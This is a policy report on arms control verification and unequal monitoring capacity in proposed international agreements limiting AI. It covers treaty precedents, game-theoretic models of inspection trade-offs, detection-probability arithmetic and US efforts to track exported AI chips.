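# Unequal AI monitoring and the political neutrality of verification bodies

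## Arms control verification and what AI adds to it

Arms control verification is the process by which states judge whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it, using evidence from satellites, sensors, inspections, and written records. Collecting this evidence is called monitoring. The United States and the Soviet Union began verifying limits on each other's missiles in the 1970s, and most countries later joined treaties that extended verification to chemical weapons and nuclear tests.

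Artificial intelligence helps to analyse the evidence used in verification, and has itself become something that states may want to limit and therefore to check. A few states and companies hold most of the capability for both. Monitoring is unequal when one party can watch, analyse or withhold more than another under the same agreement. The parties who see less must decide whether to believe those who see more. One remedy is a verification body, an organisation that the parties set up or use to monitor and report so that they need not rely on each other's word. This works only if the parties think the body is neutral.

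### The steps of verification

Before anyone can verify compliance with an arms control agreement, the parties have to agree on what it covers, which can take years. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, for more than a decade. In 2025, they still disagreed on whether a weapon must identify targets as well as select them to fall under the rules (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*).

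Once the parties have a definition, verification starts with each party declaring what it has and where. New START, for example, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, the treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers, including those not in use. The two governments regularly exchanged figures and notified each other of changes. A declaration gives the other side something definite to test. Confirming that one missile carries the four warheads its owner declared is far easier than counting a country's arsenal from nothing.

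Monitoring comes next. Under New START, satellites photographed silos, airfields and submarine ports, and inspectors made eighteen short-notice visits a year to nuclear bases before the pandemic, according to *Nukes Without Limits* from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Analysts then compare these observations with what the other side declared and look for innocent explanations of any mismatch, such as a missile missing from its silo because it is in a repair shop.

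Verification leads to a finding, a formal statement of what the evidence shows about a party's compliance. The US State Department judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* repeats that judgement. There were no inspectors at Russian bases by then, so the department could hardly have made a firmer finding.

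In the last step, the parties decide how to respond. They can ask for an explanation (New START had a standing committee of both sides for this), impose penalties or leave the treaty. Strictly speaking, verification is over by this point, but the earlier steps are judged by whether they allow an effective response. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, held that verification is effective if it detects a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. By that test, a regime may miss small violations and still be effective. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) adds the easier aim of making states unsure that they will escape detection, which may deter them from cheating.

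### Who does the checking

A state can check compliance with an arms control agreement without entering the other party's territory by using its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. The Soviet-American agreements of 1972 relied on these alone, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its forces from them. This arrangement asks little of the monitored state, which does not have to admit foreign inspectors. However, satellites can count missile silos but cannot detect how many warheads each missile carries. The state that takes the images also controls them, so a party without satellites sees only what others choose to share.

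Two parties can also inspect each other, as the United States and Russia did under New START. Reciprocity encourages both sides to cooperate, because a side that obstructs the other's inspectors can expect the same treatment for its own. It also makes the arrangement fragile, because when one side stops cooperating, the other may respond in kind. After Vladimir Putin halted access in 2023, the United States withheld some of its own data, and there was no third party to continue the inspections.

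Mutual inspection becomes impractical when a treaty has many parties. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, so more than 18,000 pairs of states would have to inspect each other. A verification body can inspect on behalf of all members instead, and three such bodies matter for the comparison with AI.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras in nuclear plants. Its board of member governments decides whether a state has broken its obligations.

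The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversaw the destruction of its members' declared stockpiles, which they completed in 2023. It also inspects chemical plants that could produce new weapons. Any member that suspects a violation may demand a challenge inspection at short notice, though none did so in the organisation's first 25 years.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of about 300 stations that record tremors, sound waves and traces of radioactivity. It sends the data and its own analysis to member states, which judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. It cannot yet carry out on-site inspections because the treaty has never entered into force.

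The CTBTO stops after analysing the data, while the IAEA goes on to make a finding. The designers of a verification body choose how many of these steps to assign it, and each extra step gives a party that dislikes the result one more thing to attack.

### AI as an instrument and as an object

In verification, AI does some of the analysis that people used to do. Suppose a treaty limits missile silos, and satellites photograph a desert province every day. No team of analysts can study every image, but a model trained on pictures of known silos can scan the whole province for similar excavations and pass a few dozen candidates to a person. The same approach works on camera footage from a nuclear plant or on seismic records, so AI can help verify agreements that don't mention AI. Two parties with identical photographs may learn different amounts from them because one has a better model.

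AI is an object of verification when an agreement limits AI itself, for example by banning training runs above a certain size. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and the most capable models need thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describes how inspectors could check compliance. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian group that believes building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone.) Inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and look for tampering, while the operator logs what the chips do. The inspectors then rerun a fraction of the logged work on computers that both sides trust, and if the results differ, the log is false. Power use and network traffic give further clues, since large training runs need unusually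 fast connections between chips. MIRI thinks visits and chip counts could begin almost at once, but not the methods that rely on secure chips, because a well-resourced state might extract a chip's secret key and forge its reports.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that a verifier has to confirm both that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is and that the state is doing no large-scale computing it hasn't declared, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. They list six sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a state that cheated would have to evade several at once. But states will probably be able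 to circumvent the three technical sources until much more research succeeds, and nobody knows how well the human sources would work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

Inspectors may also need to verify how AI is used inside a weapon. Mittelsteadt's example is a rule that a human must decide on the use of force. Inspecting all the software in a military drone would overwhelm the inspectors and expose secrets that no state will give up, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Mittelsteadt proposes opening only the part that releases the weapon. Inspectors would trace where that part's commands come from. If any can come from a part they cannot inspect, they would assume that an AI could be sending them.

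Nitze's test looks harder to pass for AI than for missiles. States build up arsenals over years, but Baker and colleagues define the large-scale computing they want to oversee as thousands of chips running for several months. A verifier that takes half a year to reach a finding might therefore report it after the forbidden model exists. A finished model is also much easier to copy than a missile.

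AI can be both the tool used for verification and the thing being verified. An AI system might examine a data centre's activity and report only whether it looks like AI training, so the operator would not have to show the data to a human inspector. The parties would then have to trust one AI system to check another.

### Who holds these capabilities now

Very few companies design AI chips. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. All three companies are American. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip. China's main designer, Huawei, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to an estimate in *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI.

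Most of the finished chips go to the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including what China makes itself. The American share is still growing and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China holds around 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Epoch builds these estimates largely from customs records. The method works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, but it gives less information about chips that smugglers move afterwards.

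Commercial satellites are more widely owned. Planet and Vantor in the United States, Airbus in Europe, ICEYE in Finland and Chang Guang in China all sell images, so a government with no satellite of its own can buy the kind of pictures that only superpowers had in the 1970s. The seller's government can still block access, as Washington did to Ukraine for several days in March 2025. Buying images also does not give a state the computing power or trained models to search them at scale, and the chip figures apply to that capacity too.

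The United States is in the strongest position to monitor others under almost any agreement. Under an agreement on AI, it would also have the most to open to inspection, because most AI chips are there. The AI Index counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. China would have less to open and fewer means of its own to check what the United States declares. Each government could therefore argue, with some justification, that the same inspection regime was unfair.

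### What neutrality means

A verification body is neutral if it applies the same rules, access requirements and standard of proof to every party and serves no party's aims beyond verification, even when it finds against one party.

Neutrality differs from independence, which concerns who can give the body orders, cut its budget or dismiss its head. Independence protects neutrality but does not guarantee it. Inspectors no government can dismiss may still demand less proof against a state they distrust than against one they like. A body staffed by officials on loan from governments might treat all parties alike, but the parties would have little reason to count on it.

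A neutral body will still inspect and criticise some parties more than others, because parties own different numbers of facilities and some of them cheat. It also has no duty to keep quiet about violations, since withholding evidence to stay on good terms with everyone would favour the violator. In 2020 an OPCW team concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine against the town of Ltamenah in 2017, and Syria and Russia dismissed the conclusion as political. The test of such a complaint is whether the OPCW would have accepted the same evidence against any other member.

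A harder case is a body that inspects only one state. Suppose an agreement opens every data centre with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips to inspection. State A has forty such sites and state B has none, so every inspection takes place in A, and A's government complains of bias.

The number of inspections does not support the complaint, because the rule is general and would apply to B as soon as it built a large site. But if the body inspects A and takes B's word that it has no large sites, it is using two standards of proof. B's declaration could be false, and hidden data centres are half of the problem that Baker and colleagues describe. The body therefore has to look for undeclared sites in both A and B. Its search in B, through satellite images, electricity use and import records, has to be about as thorough as its checks of declared sites in A. It must also use what it learns only for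 the purpose of the agreement. If officials from B can learn from the inspection reports how A's companies build their data centres, the body is serving one of B's other aims, even if its inspectors are impartial.

A might instead complain that the negotiators chose 10,000 because B's largest site has 9,000. That would be a fault in the treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the IAEA helps to verify, is openly unequal in this way. Its five recognised nuclear-weapon states allow inspection only of the civilian sites they offer, while the other members must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. Neutrality requires only that the IAEA treat members in the same legal position alike, since it cannot make the treaty equal.

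### The position in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered in September 2025 to respect the numerical limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but, as far as FAS could establish, gave no answer before the deadline. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) counts the offer as rejected. Verification under the treaty had been failing for years, and some observers had called the treaty a "zombie" once inspections stopped.

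The two countries now have mostly national technical means left for monitoring each other, which restricts what they could agree on next. The Arms Control Association, an American group that favours disarmament, wants the five recognised nuclear powers to freeze their forces and pledge not to load more warheads onto their existing missiles. Satellites could check much of the freeze but little of the pledge, because crews load warheads out of sight. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but no negotiations had begun by December.

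No treaty limits chips, data centres or training runs, and no international body verifies limits on AI. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel that gives all countries the same evidence on AI and a forum where they can discuss it, but neither conducts inspections. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The next day, he told the Security Council that this meant common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so his successor will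 have to pursue the proposal.

Chatham House, the London think tank, considers enforceable AI agreements politically untenable for the two main powers at present. The United States sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training processes. Researchers are studying how to verify such agreements anyway. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the nuclear inspectors' methods to see which could apply to AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, sorts the options into oversight, technical proof and checks built into the computing infrastructure. Some of these are much closer to working than others, and the group wants government authorities and AI companies to help test them.

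## How unequal monitoring erodes trust

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments refuse arms inspections because the inspectors would see other things too. The usual explanation for why states sign so few arms control agreements is fear of cheating, since a government that breaks an agreement in secret may gain a military advantage before anyone notices. Coe and Vaynman think this cannot be the whole explanation, because a government that has stopped building missiles can prove it by letting foreign inspectors into every factory. Inspections cost very little compared with an arms race, and with enough of them neither side has to trust the other.

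### The transparency-security trade-off

An agreement has to reveal enough to catch cheating while leaving the balance of power roughly unchanged. A state that learns too much about its rival's weaknesses may choose to exploit them rather than keep the agreement. More access makes cheating easier to catch but also exposes more weaknesses, and if the exposure grows too fast, no level of access will satisfy both sides.

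Coe and Vaynman express this as a game between state A, which monitors, and state B, which might arm. In each round B can secretly try to build a new weapon. The attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it doesn't succeed, A detects it with probability *τ*. *G* is what B gains from a successful attempt compared with A catching and punishing it, and *S* is what the two sides save by having an agreement instead of a war or an arms race. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, A can make it worth B's while to comply if

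(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The right side is the expected profit from cheating. The left side is the largest reward A can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that B loses it by cheating.

Suppose peace is worth 100 to the two sides together, while a war would leave A with 60 and B with 30, so *S* is 10. A secret attempt lowers B's payoff by 1, has a one in ten chance of success, and would raise B's prospects from 30 to 70 if it succeeded. B's expected gain from cheating is then 3, and A needs about a 22% chance per round of detecting a failed attempt. If A's satellites can detect failed attempts at that rate, the agreement needs no inspections.

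If they cannot, B has to open its territory, which can weaken its security. B can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which in this example is worth about 33 to it. A can always attack, using what the inspectors have learned. The agreement has only 100 to divide and must give each side at least as much as it could get by these means, so it can survive inspections that raise the value of attacking for A from 60 to 67, but no further. If adequate inspections would raise that value to 75, the two sides cannot reach an agreement, although both would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon.

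Their historical evidence fits this quite well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily watch the docks. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspections, since a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material had run so low that inspectors would have shown France how little Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was worth. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles provided for narrower inspections instead, with a sensor at a Soviet missile plant that detected banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted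 ones.

A government may use spying as an excuse to reject an agreement it dislikes for other reasons, but much of this evidence comes from internal papers, where the British Admiralty had no need for excuses. It is harder to tell how often the trade-off decides the outcome. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure what share of failed negotiations the trade-off explains.

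Two equally capable states would face the same trade-off, but inequality makes it worse for one of them. If A and B inspect each other's bases under identical rules, and A has far better software for interpreting the results, the rules may be safe for A but not for B.

### What AI does to the trade-off

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) argues that whether a new monitoring technology makes agreements easier depends on three things, including how much one state can see without the other's consent. Images that a satellite would take with or without an agreement create no new danger for the state below, so better unilateral monitoring widens the range of possible agreements.

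Another is demonstrable control, the ability to limit what a monitoring tool collects and to prove that limit to the party being watched. A fixed camera has a known view and resolution, but a human inspector can look around, and the hosts cannot know what he remembers even if they confiscate his notebook.

Lastly, most new methods of concealment probably help states hide both violations and unrelated secrets. When states can hide violations more easily, agreements become harder because the other side will demand more access. But that access is also safer to grant if states can protect their unrelated secrets.

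Vaynman judged that small satellites would make agreements more likely and AI would make them less likely. AI would speed up the search of images, which would help with agreements that need no inspections. But it failed in strange ways on unfamiliar data, and it could produce fake images or help a state disguise a tank as a delivery truck. Her main objection was that states could not easily demonstrate control over the technology. They kept their algorithms secret, and even the developers could not explain a neural network's conclusions. A state could prove what its software did only by giving away knowledge with other military uses. Meanwhile, the watched state no longer knew what to hide, because software might combine harmless details into something damaging.

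Some of these premises have changed. American and Chinese companies now publish capable models that anyone can download and run, so two rivals could examine the same model without either revealing a secret. Researchers can also find some of the concepts inside a neural network and strengthen or suppress them, though they are far from fully explaining how a large model reaches an answer. Neither development lets the watched state know what its rival will later do with the data on its own computers and with its own software, so that part of Vaynman's objection still stands.

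Verification bodies have also begun using AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how the nuclear test ban organisation uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes and how the IAEA is applying it to remote monitoring. Finding nuclear sites without human help remains difficult because states disguise them.

Allison and Herzog give more reason to worry about concealment than Vaynman did. Fake images are easier to make than in 2021, and a language model may replace some of the specialists a secret weapons programme would otherwise have to recruit. Companies improve such models continually for commercial reasons, while inspection agencies tend to upgrade their methods after a crisis. Allison and Herzog simulate the race between detection and concealment with an index that starts at 50 for detection and 20 for concealment.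 They chose these numbers to reflect the common view that detection is ahead, so the simulation illustrates how that lead could disappear but cannot predict when.

Vaynman was writing about AI as a tool for monitoring other weapons. When the limits apply to AI itself, the trade-off depends on two properties that *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) identified in technologies with both civilian and military uses: how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart, and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widespread.

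AI in general does badly on both counts, and Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept in *The Manhattan Trap* that arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, because a project to build it would need the very largest data centres, and states could keep their military AI in other buildings. They concede that this would become harder if developers learned to spread the work over many small sites.

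In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) is less confident about the separation. The same group of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

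### Four routes to distrust

Unequal monitoring can create distrust through fear of espionage, selective accusations, dependence on a supplier, and withdrawal of cooperation. Any of these can begin without anyone breaking the agreement.

American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence officers, and both governments quietly accepted this. Each could estimate what a trained observer would notice and knew that its own officers were doing the same. Fear of espionage grows when a state cannot make that estimate. Daley gives the example of a laboratory that reports only summary figures on its chip use. Over several months, the figures may reveal the timing of its experiments, and if a rival combines them with data on power consumption, hiring and satellite images, they may reveal when the laboratory's next model is due. The rival can also store the figures and analyse them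 again in five years with better software. A state that is behind in AI has little idea how much a rival could learn this way, so it has to assume the rival would learn a lot.

The stronger state can have the same fear. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly over each other's territory with agreed sensors on observable routes. The United States left in November 2020, after a debate in which critics claimed that Russia was using the flights to study American infrastructure. Vaynman notes that many experts doubted the claim. It still carried weight in the debate, even though the treaty offered far more control over data collection than AI software does.

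When only one side can produce the evidence, it can choose whom to accuse and when. Suppose A announces that B has a hidden data centre but withholds the image, because publishing it would reveal how good A's cameras are. B cannot rebut the charge, and other parties cannot judge it. Vaynman observes that accusations based on intelligence often sound like "just trust us". A can also stay silent about a violation. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, whose research Vaynman cites, found that states hesitate to reveal a violation when doing so would expose their sources. Outsiders cannot tell whether A is silent to protect its sources, to protect an ally, or to save the accusation for a more useful moment.

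Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never reports cheating that did not happen. They note that more false alarms would make an agreement harder to sustain, because A may punish B even if B complies. An accusation that B cannot test has much the same effect, whether it is an honest mistake or a lie, because B has less reason to comply if compliance no longer protects it.

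Commercial satellite images make such accusations easier to check. *Private Eyes in the Sky* found in survey experiments that these images strengthened or weakened the effect of government claims on public opinion, depending on what they showed. Foreign ministries may be harder to sway than survey respondents. But a guilty state could also publish a fake image, and its accuser might have to reveal its own capabilities to expose the fake.

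A state that buys evidence instead of collecting it depends on its supplier. France sold Iraq satellite images until Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. According to *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*, an American military study, the cutoff left the United States with a temporary monopoly on satellite reconnaissance of the battlefield. Iraq was preparing for war, not checking a treaty, and few people would blame France. But a supplier is most likely to cut a customer off during a crisis, when the customer also most needs to check an accusation. The United States similarly suspended Ukraine's access to images in 2025. A state that rents its AI models or computing power from a foreign company faces the same risk, and it may put less trust in a verification regime that works only while its rival allows it to.

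Any of these worries can lead a state to withdraw cooperation. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that plans to cheat has a reason to expel the inspectors first. Its rival will respond at once, but can no longer use up-to-date inside information in an attack. A state that fears attack but has no plan to cheat has the same reason to expel them. Observers see only the expulsion in both cases and may assume guilt, as Washington did when Iraq obstructed UN inspectors before the 2003 war. Withdrawal also tends to spread, as when Russia left the Open Skies Treaty the year after the United States did. In AI, objections can begin before there is any agreement to leave, as China's reaction to tracking features in American chips suggests.

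### How better analysis can make things worse

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that these problems make one another worse. He imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let a joint technical body monitor it. Both countries may continue to develop AI, and the agreement is meant only to keep them from surprising each other.

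Suppose China worries about what the United States could infer from its chip records using American software, so it supplies fewer of them. The United States is then less sure that China is complying. Better software restores some of that confidence, but it also makes it harder for China to know what the remaining records reveal. China plans for the worst case and withholds more, while the United States asks for more access to settle its doubts. Better software can therefore make agreement harder.

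Domestic politics keeps the loop going, because no instrument can determine how much uncertainty is acceptable. In 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and Washington asked for seven, but neither number came from seismologists. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, though this would have been difficult to do without leaving other signs. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise present every imaginable evasion as proof that verification is impossible, and each demand for certainty would require more intrusive monitoring.

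Daley supports this with reasoning and historical parallels rather than measurements. The loop need not escalate. If China withholds a little and American software makes up the difference, Washington has no reason to ask for more. In the negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, the United States even reduced its demands once it pictured Soviet inspectors in its own factories. Reciprocity restrained both sides, because each had to accept the same inspections it demanded. That restraint is weaker when most of the inspections fall on one party, so Daley's loop is more dangerous in an unequal agreement.

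Daley also assumes that both governments want to avoid surprises. A government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would rather keep its progress secret, and no monitoring technology will change that. When both governments do want to avoid surprises, his main remedy is filterability, which means that monitoring reveals whether a party is complying but not its other secrets, and that the monitored party can check this.

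### Unequal monitoring that worked

The superpowers lived with unequal satellites for decades, which counts against the argument so far. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the Soviet Union at first regarded American photographic satellites as a breach of international law, essentially no different from the U-2 spy plane it had shot down in 1960. By 1972 the Soviet Union had satellites of its own and was willing to base agreements on them.

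The United States and the Soviet Union knew different amounts about each other's satellites, and this inequality helped verification. Vaynman explains that American verification relied partly on the Soviets not knowing when a satellite was overhead or what it could see. In 1979, when Washington feared that the Soviet Union had obtained these secrets, leaders in Congress asked whether satellites could still verify the next treaty. More equal knowledge threatened the agreement because it would have made hiding easier.

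This history shows that states can accept unequal monitoring when they can't prevent it, when the agreement doesn't add to it, and when each sees enough for its own purposes. It does not prove the monitoring was especially good. According to The Space Review, by the early 1970s some Americans were overestimating what the satellites could do, which worried the people who built and ran them.

Monitoring without consent may also have broader benefits. Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke compared the spread of reconnaissance satellites with armed disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they conclude that satellites appear to have made the world more stable, since a surprise attack is harder to prepare under observation. States with satellites also tend to be rich and powerful, so the effect is hard to isolate. The benefit is limited for AI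 because satellites can show where a large data centre is and whether it is growing, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. An inspector needs the owner's cooperation to find that out.

A weak state may also prefer a neutral body to its own limited monitoring. The nuclear test ban organisation serves even members that have no earthquake sensors. It explains its methods to them and practises verification with them, which Vaynman regards as an advantage over more secretive tools. Coe and Vaynman agree that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off by inspecting everything and reporting only on compliance. Both sides would have to believe that it would report violations by either of them and that neither had planted spies in it. The test ban organisation has an easier task than an AI inspectorate would, because its sensors detect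 explosions from far away rather than from inside a laboratory.

Some agreements do not require trust. In her book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including some that victors imposed on defeated states. Under the Treaty of Versailles, Germany had little choice but to let Allied inspectors supervise its disarmament, and both the British and the French thought the inspections worked. As the Allies withdrew their inspectors in the 1920s, the British began to worry about whether they could still tell what Germany was doing. Neither the United States nor China can impose inspections on the other.

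### Strong verification and equal parties

If inequality damages verification, agreements between equals should have the strongest verification provisions. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from a project at Uppsala University. In April 2026, about 60 arms control specialists and students spent two days working with the university's treaty data, and one team scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification.

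The score combines six features. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access have the greatest weight, at 2.0 each. Whether inspections start automatically and how much of a weapon's life cycle they cover have a weight of 1.5 each. The independence of the inspectors and provisions on national technical means have lower weights. Users of the team's online tool can change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

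| Agreement | Score | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 | United States, Soviet Union |
| New START | 56.8 | United States, Russia |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | 53.7 | United States, Soviet Union |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 | Iran, six powers and the EU |
| Open Skies | 36.5 | More than 30 states |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 | More than 180 states |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 | More than 50 states |
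| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 | More than 90 states |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. The convention on biological weapons, which could kill millions, scored near the bottom. Wan and colleagues conclude that political conditions explain the exceptions better than danger does. They attribute the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning that the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and equal ability to insist on strict verification.

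The conclusion is plausible, but the scores give it only modest support. The team inferred symmetry from the top of the ranking rather than measuring it, and three of the top four agreements are between the United States and either the Soviet Union or its successor, Russia. The scoring also gives independent inspectors less weight, which favours treaties under which the parties inspect each other. Finally, the scores measure a treaty's provisions rather than trust or performance, so New START ranks second even though its inspections had stopped years before it expired.

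The Iran deal was plainly unequal, since Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions, yet it still ranks fourth. Coe and Vaynman explain this by which sites were inspected, not by symmetry. The deal opened civilian sites such as reactors and enrichment plants, where inspectors would learn little of military value, and kept routine inspections out of military bases. An unequal agreement can have strong verification if the inspected places contain few other secrets. A separate article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, lists assumptions that deserve another look, including the belief that arms control must preserve parity and symmetry.

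### When inequality does harm

Unequal monitoring damages trust more under some rules than others. Suppose the United States and China agreed to ban new data centres above a certain size. Both governments could look for construction by satellite, and neither would have to admit an inspector. The United States might search the images faster, but this advantage would do little damage to trust. If it accused China of building a forbidden site, anyone could buy a satellite image of the place and check.

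The second rule would limit the size of training runs, so each side would need records from inside the other's data centres. These records are useful for purposes other than verification, and the party with better software can extract more from them. The other party cannot find out what its rival has extracted. If an accusation rests on a secret analysis of the records, the accused cannot repeat the analysis. If only the accuser has suitable software or enough computing power, no third party can repeat it either.

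The harm also grows with the stakes. A rule can pass Nitze's test despite many doubts if breaking it would bring only a small advantage. But if governments believe that a single hidden training run could decide the competition, they will demand near certainty and therefore very deep access. The watched side will then have the most to lose from granting that access.

Equal monitoring capability would remove much of this danger, but states can reduce it even if one side still sees more. The weaker party needs to be able to detect a serious violation, know what information the other side has taken from it, and test accusations using evidence that the accuser cannot withhold.

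## Measuring who can watch whom, with chip tracking as the example

Designers of a verification regime should first find out what each party can already do, because the complaint that the other side sees more can have several causes, and each needs a different fix. A party may lack satellite images, have plenty of images but nobody to interpret them, or rent both the images and the analysis from a rival who can cut it off.

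### A checklist of inequalities

Seven questions cover most of the ways in which monitoring can be unequal.

- Whom do the monitors watch? A rule can apply to everyone on paper and to one party in practice, if only that party owns sites large enough to fall under it.
- Who collects the evidence? This means counting satellites, sensors and inspectors, and how often each party can use them.
- Who analyses it? Trained staff, AI models and computing power all matter here.
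- Who makes the equipment? The maker knows its weak points and could add functions that it hasn't declared.
- Who holds the data? Whoever keeps a copy can analyse it again years later, for any purpose.
- Who knows how the tools work? A party that doesn't know how often a tool errs cannot judge an accusation that relies on it.
- Who can switch the tools off? It may be the supplier, the supplier's government or the state that hosts the sensors.

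The designers should answer each question for every party, and then again for a crisis, when a usually reliable supplier may no longer be reliable. They should also ask parties to prove the abilities they claim. For example, a government that says it can analyse satellite images could find known sites in a set of test images.

A party's lead on one of the seven questions rarely ruins a regime, but the danger is greater when the same party leads on all seven, because the others then have no means of checking it.

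### Putting a number on the difference

Some of these inequalities can be expressed as a probability of detection. Suppose a state starts building something an agreement forbids, and the work stays visible from above for 30 days until a roof covers it. Each satellite image has a probability of 0.2 of revealing the violation, since clouds, bad angles and tired analysts account for the rest. A state that takes *n* images misses the violation in all of them with probability 0.8ⁿ, so its chance of detecting it is

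1 − 0.8ⁿ

State A looks every day and has a 99.9% chance of detection over the month. State B can afford four images in that time and has a 59% chance. A also finds out sooner, which matters under Nitze's test. A reaches 59% after four days, while B needs the whole month.

Eleven images would raise B's chance of finding the violation above 90%. B could get the same result with four images by buying better software, if that software gave each image a 44% chance of revealing the violation. If the work stayed visible for a year and B kept looking four times a month, B would be practically certain to find it, and A's advantage would hardly matter. Designers should therefore focus more on whether the weaker party can see enough than on how much more the stronger party can see.

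The formula assumes that each image gives an independent chance of detection. If the violator has camouflaged the site well, the thirtieth image may be as useless as the first, and A's 99.9% is far too high. The formula also assumes that the violator cannot predict when the other side will look. A state that knows the satellite's timetable can cover the site whenever the satellite passes over.

Looking more often also produces more mistakes. If each image has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, A has a 26% chance of at least one in the month and B only 4%. A will make more false accusations than B unless it waits for confirmation.

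### Why the United States wants to track chips

American efforts to track exported AI chips are a useful test of the checklist because one country would hold almost every advantage on it. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the diversion of chips to China and other unauthorised countries indisputable, though nobody knows how large it is. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion.

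Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual smuggling method. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country buys the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others 10,000. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the restrictions, has too few staff to follow them all.

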